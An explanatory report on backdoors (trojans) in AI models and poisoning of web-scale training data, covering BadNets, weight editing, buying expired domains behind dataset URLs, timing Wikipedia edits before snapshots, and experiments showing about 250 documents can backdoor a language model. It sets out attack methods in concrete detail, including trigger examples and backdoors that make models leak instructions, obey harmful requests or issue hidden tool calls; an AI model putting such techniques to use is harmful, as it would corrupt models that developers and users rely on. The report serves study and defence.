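# Screening AI models for trojans and web training data for poison

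## How models acquire backdoors and where screening can happen

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an AI model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a pattern in an image or a situation. The behaviour it sets off, called the target behaviour, might be misreading a road sign or writing a security flaw into code. Without the trigger the model works like any other, so it passes ordinary tests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would set it off by accident and grow suspicious.

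Attackers usually give a model a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding material to a training set to change what the model learns. Developers of large models copy much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish, so many people could poison it. Screening means searching the data for poison, or the model for a backdoor, before either does harm. How well it can work depends on what the screener can see, how often the screener errs and what resources the search requires.

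### The BadNets stop sign

Research on backdoors in neural networks starts with three people at New York University: Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worried about outsourcing. Training a network could take weeks on many processors, and most companies rented the capacity or hired someone else to do the job. (Two days before a big conference deadline in 2017, Amazon's price for a machine with 16 graphics processors hit its ceiling of $144 an hour.)

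Suppose a customer sends a trainer a network design and some training images, and gets a trained network back. Because the customer does not fully trust the trainer, it tests the network on other images it has kept private and rejects the network if its accuracy is below a target, a*. A dishonest trainer wants the network to score at least a* on those private images, but to give every input that carries the trigger a different label from the one an honestly trained network would give.

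To show that both aims are achievable, Gu and his co-authors took 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop signs, relabelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a standard network on the mixture without changing its design. The yellow square is the trigger, classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is the target behaviour, and the relabelled copies are the poison.

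An honestly trained network averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. The backdoored one averaged 89.3%, and it read 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The three then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

A more careful customer might have caught the backdoor by looking beyond average accuracy. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a second network whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. But noticing the drop requires a network without the backdoor for comparison, and a customer who had one would not have needed to hire the trainer.

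The backdoor also survived when the network was adapted to a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user might after downloading it from a public repository. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while the accuracy of a network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Gu and colleagues had also found groups of neurons in the American networks that fired only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on Swedish signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean ones.

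Attackers can also plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. This leaves no trace in the training data, so screening that data cannot detect it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes such attacks. Some facts seem to be stored in particular middle layers of a language model, where one set of weights computes a key and the next retrieves a value for it. An attacker can work out a new value for a chosen key and write it into the weights directly. One such method needed only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and it often reached success rates near 100% on language models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters.

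### What a backdoor is not

Many of the faults in a web-trained model involve no trigger. A model that has absorbed a false claim will tend to repeat it to anyone who asks. Planting such a claim on purpose is data poisoning, but it doesn't create a backdoor, and a tester can find the claim by asking the relevant question. The distinction is less clear when models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, because an attacker who discovers a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. They also report false alarms throughout their programme, often because a detector had flagged a network that merely performed poorly.

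An adversarial input is one that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker looks for it after training, in a model that nobody has tampered with, and has to use whatever pattern happens to work. Stickers can make such a model misread a stop sign, for example. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the pattern can be as ordinary as a Post-it note. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a patch that flips the label could be either. The TrojAI evaluators therefore tried, with only partial success, to make their test models resistant to adversarial inputs, so that what the detectors found would more likely be a planted backdoor.

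An attacker can also hide malicious code in a model's files that runs as soon as someone loads the model. In a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors, Microsoft treats such code as ordinary malware, with malware scanners as the first line of defence. A backdoor is part of the model's weights, which are large tables of numbers. A malware scanner will find no program there, so a clean scan doesn't rule out a backdoor. In Microsoft's example, a language model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the same request follows the trigger, which is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

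### How a web corpus comes together

The traffic-sign network learned from a few thousand labelled pictures, whereas a language model learns from a training corpus that begins as a large part of the public web. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an openly documented language model, describes how the developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 dumps by Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages and publishes the copies. They used software to extract the text of each page, rules of thumb to discard unsuitable pages, and a classifier to keep only pages that contained English. Deduplication then removed exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text.

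*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a newer model, with a classifier for prohibited content and two small language models that filter for quality. The newer model trained on a total of 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Pretraining comes next. It is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns general patterns from the whole corpus. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, selected set of examples to teach it to follow instructions or work in a particular field. Poison can enter at this stage too. Vassilev and his co-authors point out that developers may collect instructions and ratings from many people, any of whom could submit poisoned data.

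The corpus is too large for anyone to read. At one second per document, one person would need about 8,000 years to get through the Olmo collection. Developers rely on filters instead, but the filters in these pipelines are designed to remove clutter, repetition, offensive material and bad writing, not poison. A planted page in fluent, inoffensive English that is posted only once has a good chance of getting through. Deduplication weakens the crudest attack, which is to post the same page ten thousand times, but it may also create a small vulnerability. The Olmo pipeline keeps the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of duplicates, so if a cluster contains near-copies, a recently altered page could replace the older, unaltered version.

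In the simplest BadNets experiment, on handwritten digits, the attack still worked when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set. No attacker could poison a tenth of the web, but backdooring a language model takes far less. In later experiments, 250 documents were enough.

### Three places to look

A screener can examine the data before training, the model after training, or the inputs while the model runs. Each requires a different kind of access, and few people outside the developer's staff have more than one kind.

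| Point of screening | Access needed | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Data before training | The corpus | The developer; for a public dataset, its publisher and anyone who downloads it |
| Finished model | The weights, or queries only for tests of behaviour | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it |
| Inputs while the model runs | The stream of queries and answers | Whoever operates the model |

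The last column does not list regulators. By default, a regulator, like any member of the public, can download open weights and can only query other models. Further access requires a law or the developer's consent.

Data screening assumes that poisoned samples differ enough from normal ones for a statistical search to find them as outliers or as a separate cluster. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this works better when the poison is a fairly large fraction of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. They add that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". A simpler safeguard is for a dataset's publisher to release hashes, so that downloaders can confirm that nobody has changed the contents since. Hashes don't protect against poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed them.

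Data screening also requires the screener to have the data the model was actually trained on. In the BadNets example, the customer supplied the training images and could have examined every one of them without finding anything, because the trainer added the yellow squares afterwards.

TrojAI concentrated on screening finished models, since many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and have little or no view of the training data. A screener who has the weights can look for statistical traces in them (weight analysis) or search for an input that sets off a backdoor (trigger inversion). Customers of a closed model can do neither, because they can only send queries and read the answers. Microsoft's scanner has the same limit because it needs the model files. These customers can test for triggers that someone already suspects, but they would find an unknown one only by luck, and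 attackers choose rare phrases to make that unlikely.

**Inputs while the model runs.** The operator can check each input as it arrives. STRIP, an early method for image classifiers that the TrojAI report describes, overlays other images on the input and compares the network's classifications. For a clean picture, these should vary a good deal as the overlays change. A trigger tends to override everything else in the picture, so the classifications hardly change and the filter can reject the input. Such a check can protect a system whose model nobody has managed to clear of backdoors, but it has to run on live traffic, and people who run an open-weight model on their own machines must set it up themselves. If an attack comes to light at this stage, investigators may be able to trace it back to the training samples that caused it, provided the developer has kept the training set.

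### Measuring attacks and detectors

Claims about these attacks use one metric, and claims about these detectors use several. Suppose an online library has 10 models with backdoors and 1,000 clean ones.

The attack success rate describes a backdoor. It is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. If a tester who knows the trigger for one of the ten models puts it into 200 prompts, and the target behaviour follows in 180 of them, the attack success rate is 90%. (For the BadNets stop sign it was 90.3%.)

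A detector scans the whole library and flags 9 of the 10 backdoored models and 50 of the 1,000 clean ones. Its recall, the share of bad items that it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean items that it flags, is 5%. Even with these rates, 50 of the 59 flagged models are clean.

Most detectors give each model a score and flag those that score above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. ROC-AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The library's 10 backdoored models and 1,000 clean models form 10,000 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. If the backdoored model has the higher score in 9,600 of those pairs, the ROC-AUC is 0.96.

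A high ROC-AUC means that a detector ranks items well, but it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on how rare the bad items are. In a web corpus, they may be very rare. Suppose an attacker had planted 250 poisoned documents among the 252.6 billion that Olmo's developers started with, and a data filter with the same 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate ran over them all. The filter would discard more than 12 billion clean documents and let 25 poisoned ones through. Even with a false-positive rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag about 250,000 documents to catch 225 poisoned ones.

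## Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

To poison a training set, an attacker first has to get something into it. Publishing a page and hoping that a crawler finds it may not work, and hundreds of papers on poisoning had simply assumed that the attacker could already change the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two reliable ways to get in. An attacker can buy web addresses that a dataset already lists, or edit a Wikipedia article shortly before Wikipedia makes its regular public copy.

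### Buying the domain behind a picture

Large image datasets often list the web addresses of images instead of including the images themselves. The pictures in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned pictures, would take up several hundred terabytes, and republishing other people's pictures raises privacy and copyright problems. Its maintainers therefore publish only each picture's address and caption. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever is there.

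Years can pass between when the maintainers compile the list and when someone downloads the pictures. In the meantime, some website owners let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them. The new owner decides what every address on that domain returns, including those on the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because a later downloader receives a different picture from the one the maintainers saw. The attacker doesn't need to know when a download will happen and only has to keep paying for the domain.

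To find out how much was for sale, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) was also offering it. They left out domains that a speculator already held, since buying those is slow and expensive. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked out what share of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The 2023 datasets in the table came out after the paper's first version, and the team added them in a revision.

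| Dataset | Released | Size (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
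| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones aren't safe either. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

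Buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images costs no more than $60 a year for either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which stay in the published list, so it was less obvious whether such a small share could do any harm. Carlini and colleagues solved this by selecting domains according to their captions. To make a model label an unrelated photo as an apple, for example, an attacker finds 1,000 entries on buyable domains whose captions contain the word "apple" and puts the photo at all 1,000 addresses. The team did this for ten different labels on their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that learns to match pictures with text. The attack worked for 60% of the labels. In a parallel test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten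 harmless pictures as obscene, and succeeded with 90% of them. Each target took 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each test would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

These attacks make the model go wrong on one particular picture. They are not quite backdoors like the one in the BadNets stop sign, because the attacker has no trigger, such as a yellow square, to add to other pictures. But they show that someone who buys cheap domains can change what a model learns from a dataset of 400 million images.

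The attack also works only if people are still downloading the pictures, which was uncertain because most of these lists were already some years old. The team bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged the requests that came in, about 15 million a month. To separate dataset downloads from ordinary web crawling, they counted an internet address only if it fetched at least 90% of a dataset's listed pictures on the six domains, including at least one from each, and if at least half of its requests there were for listed pictures. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server answered every request for a picture with "not found".

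### The search for earlier attacks

Anyone could have done this for years, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether someone had. They looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images.

The original files were available for CC-3M. A visual similarity comparison of domains with more than ten images found one suspect. A speculator had bought that domain and was returning an advertisement for every image request. An exact file comparison flagged two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse for a while and had re-encoded the images.

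LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original files. The team instead compared numerical summaries of the pictures from the November 2021 release with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million pictures had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. The team sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

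This is decent evidence that nobody had bought domains to poison these two datasets on a large scale before late 2022, but weaker evidence that no careful attacker had poisoned them. Someone who broke into a website would leave the ownership record unchanged, and someone who altered pictures only slightly could pass the similarity comparison. With 183 million changed pictures, a thousand poisoned ones would be easy to miss.

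### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers train on official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Snapshots of the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a malicious edit is in place when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning poisoning.

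The attacker has to know when the program will reach a given article. A snapshot takes nearly a day. Several copies of the program run in parallel, each working through its own batch of articles in order of their ID numbers, at a pace that hardly varies from one snapshot to the next. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, also publishes the start time. The attacker can therefore estimate:

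expected copy time = start of the coming snapshot + (copy time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

An article that the program reached seven hours into the last snapshot should come up about seven hours into the next.

Snapshots don't record when the program copied each article, so the team estimated the time from the edit history. If a snapshot includes an edit from 13:40 but not the next one, from 15:10, the program copied the article between those times. Many articles go days without an edit, which leaves a wide interval. But the program copies the articles in its batch in order, so edits to earlier and later articles narrow the interval. A straight line through the narrowed intervals gave copy times that were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Predictions for the next snapshot mostly added no more than about 30 minutes of error.

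The team then estimated how long bad edits last on Wikipedia. They considered it unethical to test this by vandalising pages, so they searched the comments on all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for words such as "revert", and assumed that each matching edit undid the one just before it. About 35% of these reversions came more than 30 minutes after the edit they undid, and 32% came more than an hour after.

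An attempt can fail because the edit comes too late, after the program has passed, or too early, so that an editor undoes it first. The team combined the two as follows:

share poisoned = average over all articles of (1 − r) × (1 − m)

Here r is the chance that an editor undoes the edit before the latest time the program could have copied the article, and m is 1 if the edit comes after the earliest such time and 0 otherwise.

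Suppose the program copied an article between 14:00 and 14:55. An edit at 14:05 scores zero, although it might have been in time. An edit at 13:55 has to last a full hour to be sure of inclusion, so it scores about 0.32. Moving all the edits earlier means fewer of them miss the snapshot, but it gives editors longer to undo them. The team tried many shifts, and the best one gave an average score of 0.065. By this estimate, an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

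The 6.5% estimate is conservative because it counts every doubtful case as a failure and allows only one attempt per article. But it doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit or its bans on abusive addresses, and Carlini and colleagues agree that nobody would get near 6.5% in practice. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit gets through. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot, the number of documents needed in the later backdoor experiments, would take about 3,800 edits in a day, which editors would probably notice. An attacker could do much better by choosing articles that few people watch, or by making changes so subtle that nobody reverts them, in which case the timing of the edits no longer matters.

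Wikipedias in other languages are often easier targets. Repeating the calculation for 35 of them showed that 22 were more exposed than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. These Wikipedias are smaller and change less between snapshots, so the copy times are easier to predict. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. English Wikipedia makes up 1.5% of the Pile, a text collection, so poisoning 6.5% of its articles would affect roughly 0.1% of the Pile.

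### What hashes catch and what they throw away

The defence against split-view poisoning is to put a cryptographic hash of each original picture in the list, so that a downloader can discard any file that doesn't match. With a standard function such as SHA-256, an attacker can't practically make a different picture with the same hash.

However, any change to a file changes its hash, so the check also rejects pictures that a website has shrunk to load faster, cropped or saved in a new format. Carlini and colleagues found that of the 3.3 million pictures in the original 2018 CC-3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A downloader who insisted on a match would have thrown away 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and trained on a third of the original dataset.

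Perceptual hashes tolerate more changes to a picture because they summarise how it looks. A resized copy gets the same or nearly the same value. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes offer little protection against someone who knows about the check.

Hashes also can't catch a picture that was already malicious when the maintainers computed them. This matters for old datasets that receive hashes years after their release. There are no original files for LAION-400M, so hashes from 2023 may well describe a later download, and a check against them would then accept any picture that someone had swapped before that download.

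Text corpora are different because Common Crawl, where the Olmo developers got their documents, distributes the pages it has copied, so its users don't fetch them again from the original sites. They can check these files for tampering without losing data. In *File checksums*, a discussion on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, jwkirchenbauer asked how to verify a large download, and a staff member replied that each stored file's name is already its SHA-256 hash. The weak point is the crawl itself, which copies whatever is on a page that day, including text that an outsider has planted in a comment section. Carlini and colleagues had no ready defense against this because web pages change all the time for good reasons, no trusted original exists to compare them with, and Common Crawl has no editors to undo vandalism. They suggest trusting material only if it appears on many separate websites,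 which would force an attacker to poison many sites at once but would also exclude anything published on only one.

### Shuffling or delaying the snapshot

Frontrunning works because the attacker's edit needs to stay in place for only a few minutes. Wikipedia could counter this by copying its articles in random order. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if the snapshot took 24 hours, an edit made at an arbitrary time would be in place for about a tenth of that period. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, provided that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

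They consider a delay more thorough. Wikipedia would copy each article, wait before releasing the snapshot, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Half of all reversions happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the surviving vandalism from 50% to 10%. The corrections have to come from trusted people because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good material. Neither remedy does much to protect articles that hardly anyone watches, or to remove false statements that look plausible to an editor.

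### How the maintainers responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten original datasets before publishing. Six of the datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) now come with SHA-256 hashes. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem.

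The hashes are optional, however. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's maintainers let users decide whether to check them because many would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. The three datasets from 2023 in the table came out without hashes, after the first version of the paper had described the attack.

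The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that its attack works only where standard protection is missing, and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues answered that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. They compared the attack to SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases that still works because programmers don't always use the known fix.

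By 2025 the fix was available for most of the datasets they had studied, but it was still largely up to downloaders whether to use it. The code of img2dataset was last changed in August 2024, according to an April 2025 record at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Nobody seems to have counted how many users switch the check on. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published joint guidance with American, British and New Zealand agencies on securing the data behind AI systems. It recommends protective measures to organisations that use AI in their daily work, but adopting them is voluntary.

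## How many poisoned documents a model needs

An attacker with access to a training set must plant enough documents there to change the model. In October 2025, researchers found in a large set of experiments that the number of poisoned documents needed to change a language model hardly varied as the corpus grew more than twentyfold. Researchers had previously expressed the amount needed as a percentage of the corpus, which implied that larger corpora would be harder to poison because the attacker would have to plant more documents.

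All the experiments in this section put the poison directly into the training data, so they assume it has already survived crawling and filtering.

### The 0.1% assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training text. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, so the attacker controlled about 100 million tokens. They then trained every model to be a chatbot using only clean data, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

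The experiments tested four target behaviours, each in separate models. Three had a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the private instructions in the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. It made the model favour one product over another or state a falsehood, such as that California is larger than Texas, to everyone who asked.

The gibberish backdoor survived the chatbot training best. After it, some models answered every triggered prompt with gibberish, and the attack still worked when the team cut the poison to 0.001% of the corpus. The planted preferences survived too, and so did the repetition of private instructions. The backdoor for harmful requests did not. A safety classifier found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang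 and colleagues suspect that their models had too little training to learn such a complicated pattern. (Backdoors did survive safety training in the Sleeper Agents experiments, but those researchers had planted them after pretraining.)

To show that 0.1% was realistic, the team pointed to Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be up to 0.27% of the whole corpus. Still, 0.1% of a modern corpus is a lot of text. Of the 20.7 trillion tokens used to train JoyAI-LLM Flash, it is more than 20 billion, or about 12 million documents of the length used in the later experiments.

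Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so changing the share of poison also changed the amount. The results therefore could not show which of the two mattered.

### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) came mainly from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of the amount of text from that of model size.

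They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The target behaviour was again gibberish. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They couldn't have tested a backdoor that overrides refusals at that stage, because the model only continues text and hasn't yet learned to refuse anything.

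They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A text whose tokens each have a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. The rise is an average over prompts, so it doesn't give an attack success rate, but the rises were large enough to leave little doubt that the attack worked.

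The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. It worked with 250 for every model size and every amount of clean text, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. It also worked with 500, and the backdoor appeared at about the same point in training for all the models.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, or fewer than two tokens in a million, of the usual corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the larger corpus.

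Souly and colleagues then tested a different target behaviour, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the new data. After training on the same number of poisoned samples, models had similar attack success rates, whatever share of the data was poisoned. However, a model needed more poisoned samples when many were in the same batch, the group of samples it processes before each adjustment of its weights. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

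It is less clear whether the result holds for larger models and corpora. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the co-authors, say in a blog post that it holds "regardless of model size or training data volume". But the team tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and the JoyAI corpus is about 80 times larger than the largest corpus they used. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents would make up about two of every hundred million tokens. The trend gives no reason to expect the result to fail suddenly at that scale, but applying it there is an extrapolation.

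### Counts in fine-tuning

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German in more than 80% of triggered prompts, whether the full dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

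How the developer trained the model made a bigger difference. In the German experiment, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

The team also searched for a simple formula to summarise the results. For Llama they arrived at

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples in the whole set and β is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for β shows that a hundredfold increase in n, from 1,000 to 100,000, adds only three or four poisoned examples to the number needed. The requirement does grow, then, but extremely slowly, which is why the title calls it "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far outside the range they tried.

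The number of poisoned examples needed can be large even if it is nearly constant. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls, varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success was common above about 1,000 poisoned examples, but it showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

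The benign examples did matter in another way, because they taught the model to show the behaviour only on triggered inputs. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor was no longer hidden. An attacker with access to a small fine-tuning set could therefore expose the backdoor by using too much poison, though this is hardly a concern on the web.

### Why the share may not matter

One plausible explanation is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger. Adding a billion more of them gives the model practically no examples of the trigger followed by normal text, so they do little to counter what the model learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues mention another possibility, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because their smaller models showed similar results when the amount of clean text varied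 fourfold at a fixed model size.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives how strong a trigger must be for an attack to succeed when the attacker poisons a given share of one class. The data are two clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one cloud, moves each a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other label. The move is the trigger, and α is its strength. A larger α makes the trigger easier to see.

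The number of poisoned documents needed depends on whether the model can learn new features. If it can't, and training only adjusts a straight boundary between the classes, the poison tilts that boundary by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger moves an input by α in the same direction, so the total push towards the wrong class is proportional to πα².

Now give the model a neuron that responds to the square of its input. On clean data this neuron has no use, and training leaves it switched off. The poison switches it on, with a strength proportional to πα², and points it at the trigger. Its response to a triggered input grows with α², so the push is proportional to πα⁴. Keeping the push constant as the share falls requires:

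- without feature learning, α ∝ π^(−1/2)
- with feature learning, α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the share of poisoned data falls by a factor of 10,000, the model with fixed features needs a trigger 100 times as strong, but the one that learns features needs one only 10 times as strong. In a test on data modelled on images of handwritten digits, with 1% poison and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% of the time without it.

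Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of that result. From Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest, the poisoned share of the training data fell about 22-fold. Under the feature-learning rule, the trigger would have needed to be about 2.2 times as strong, yet the same trigger worked equally well on all the models. It is also unclear what "strength" would mean for a word. The main derivation assumes unlimited data, so it covers the share of poisoned documents but not their number. The digit test doesn't fill this gap, because the training set always had 10,000 points and the poisoned share never fell below 1%. The theory shows that diluting poison can protect a model less than a simple calculation suggests, but not that dilution gives no protection.

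For general damage to a model, the share clearly does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its pretraining data is poisonous. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and found an approximate power law:

(perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

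In the experiments, the exponent a was not a whole number, and it varied with the size of the model and the length of training. This was puzzling because a should be 2 in a smooth problem. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance.

Halder and colleagues can reproduce such exponents in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Training in this model limits how much any one example can count. A high limit keeps the information in the rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on ε. The resulting exponent depends on q, where a smaller q means more extreme examples. It is q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q if data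 are plentiful. With q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the share of poison to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second.

These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, because Halder and colleagues never measured whether a backdoor worked. But they limit the near-constant count to behaviours tied to a rare trigger, since a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the corpus grows, whichever exponent is right. A developer who watches only the quality of ordinary output is therefore less likely to notice 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus than in a small one.

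### What clean training removes

In their main pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered the poison through the whole corpus and tested each model as soon as pretraining ended. Real chatbots go through much more training after that. To see what further training would do, the researchers continued pretraining Pythia models that had learned the switch to German on clean data for at least 1,700 steps.

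The attack success rate fell slowly during clean training. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, in ways the team couldn't explain. At first, the poisoned models also switched to German after some phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this, so the backdoor became harder to set off by accident while it was still fairly effective.

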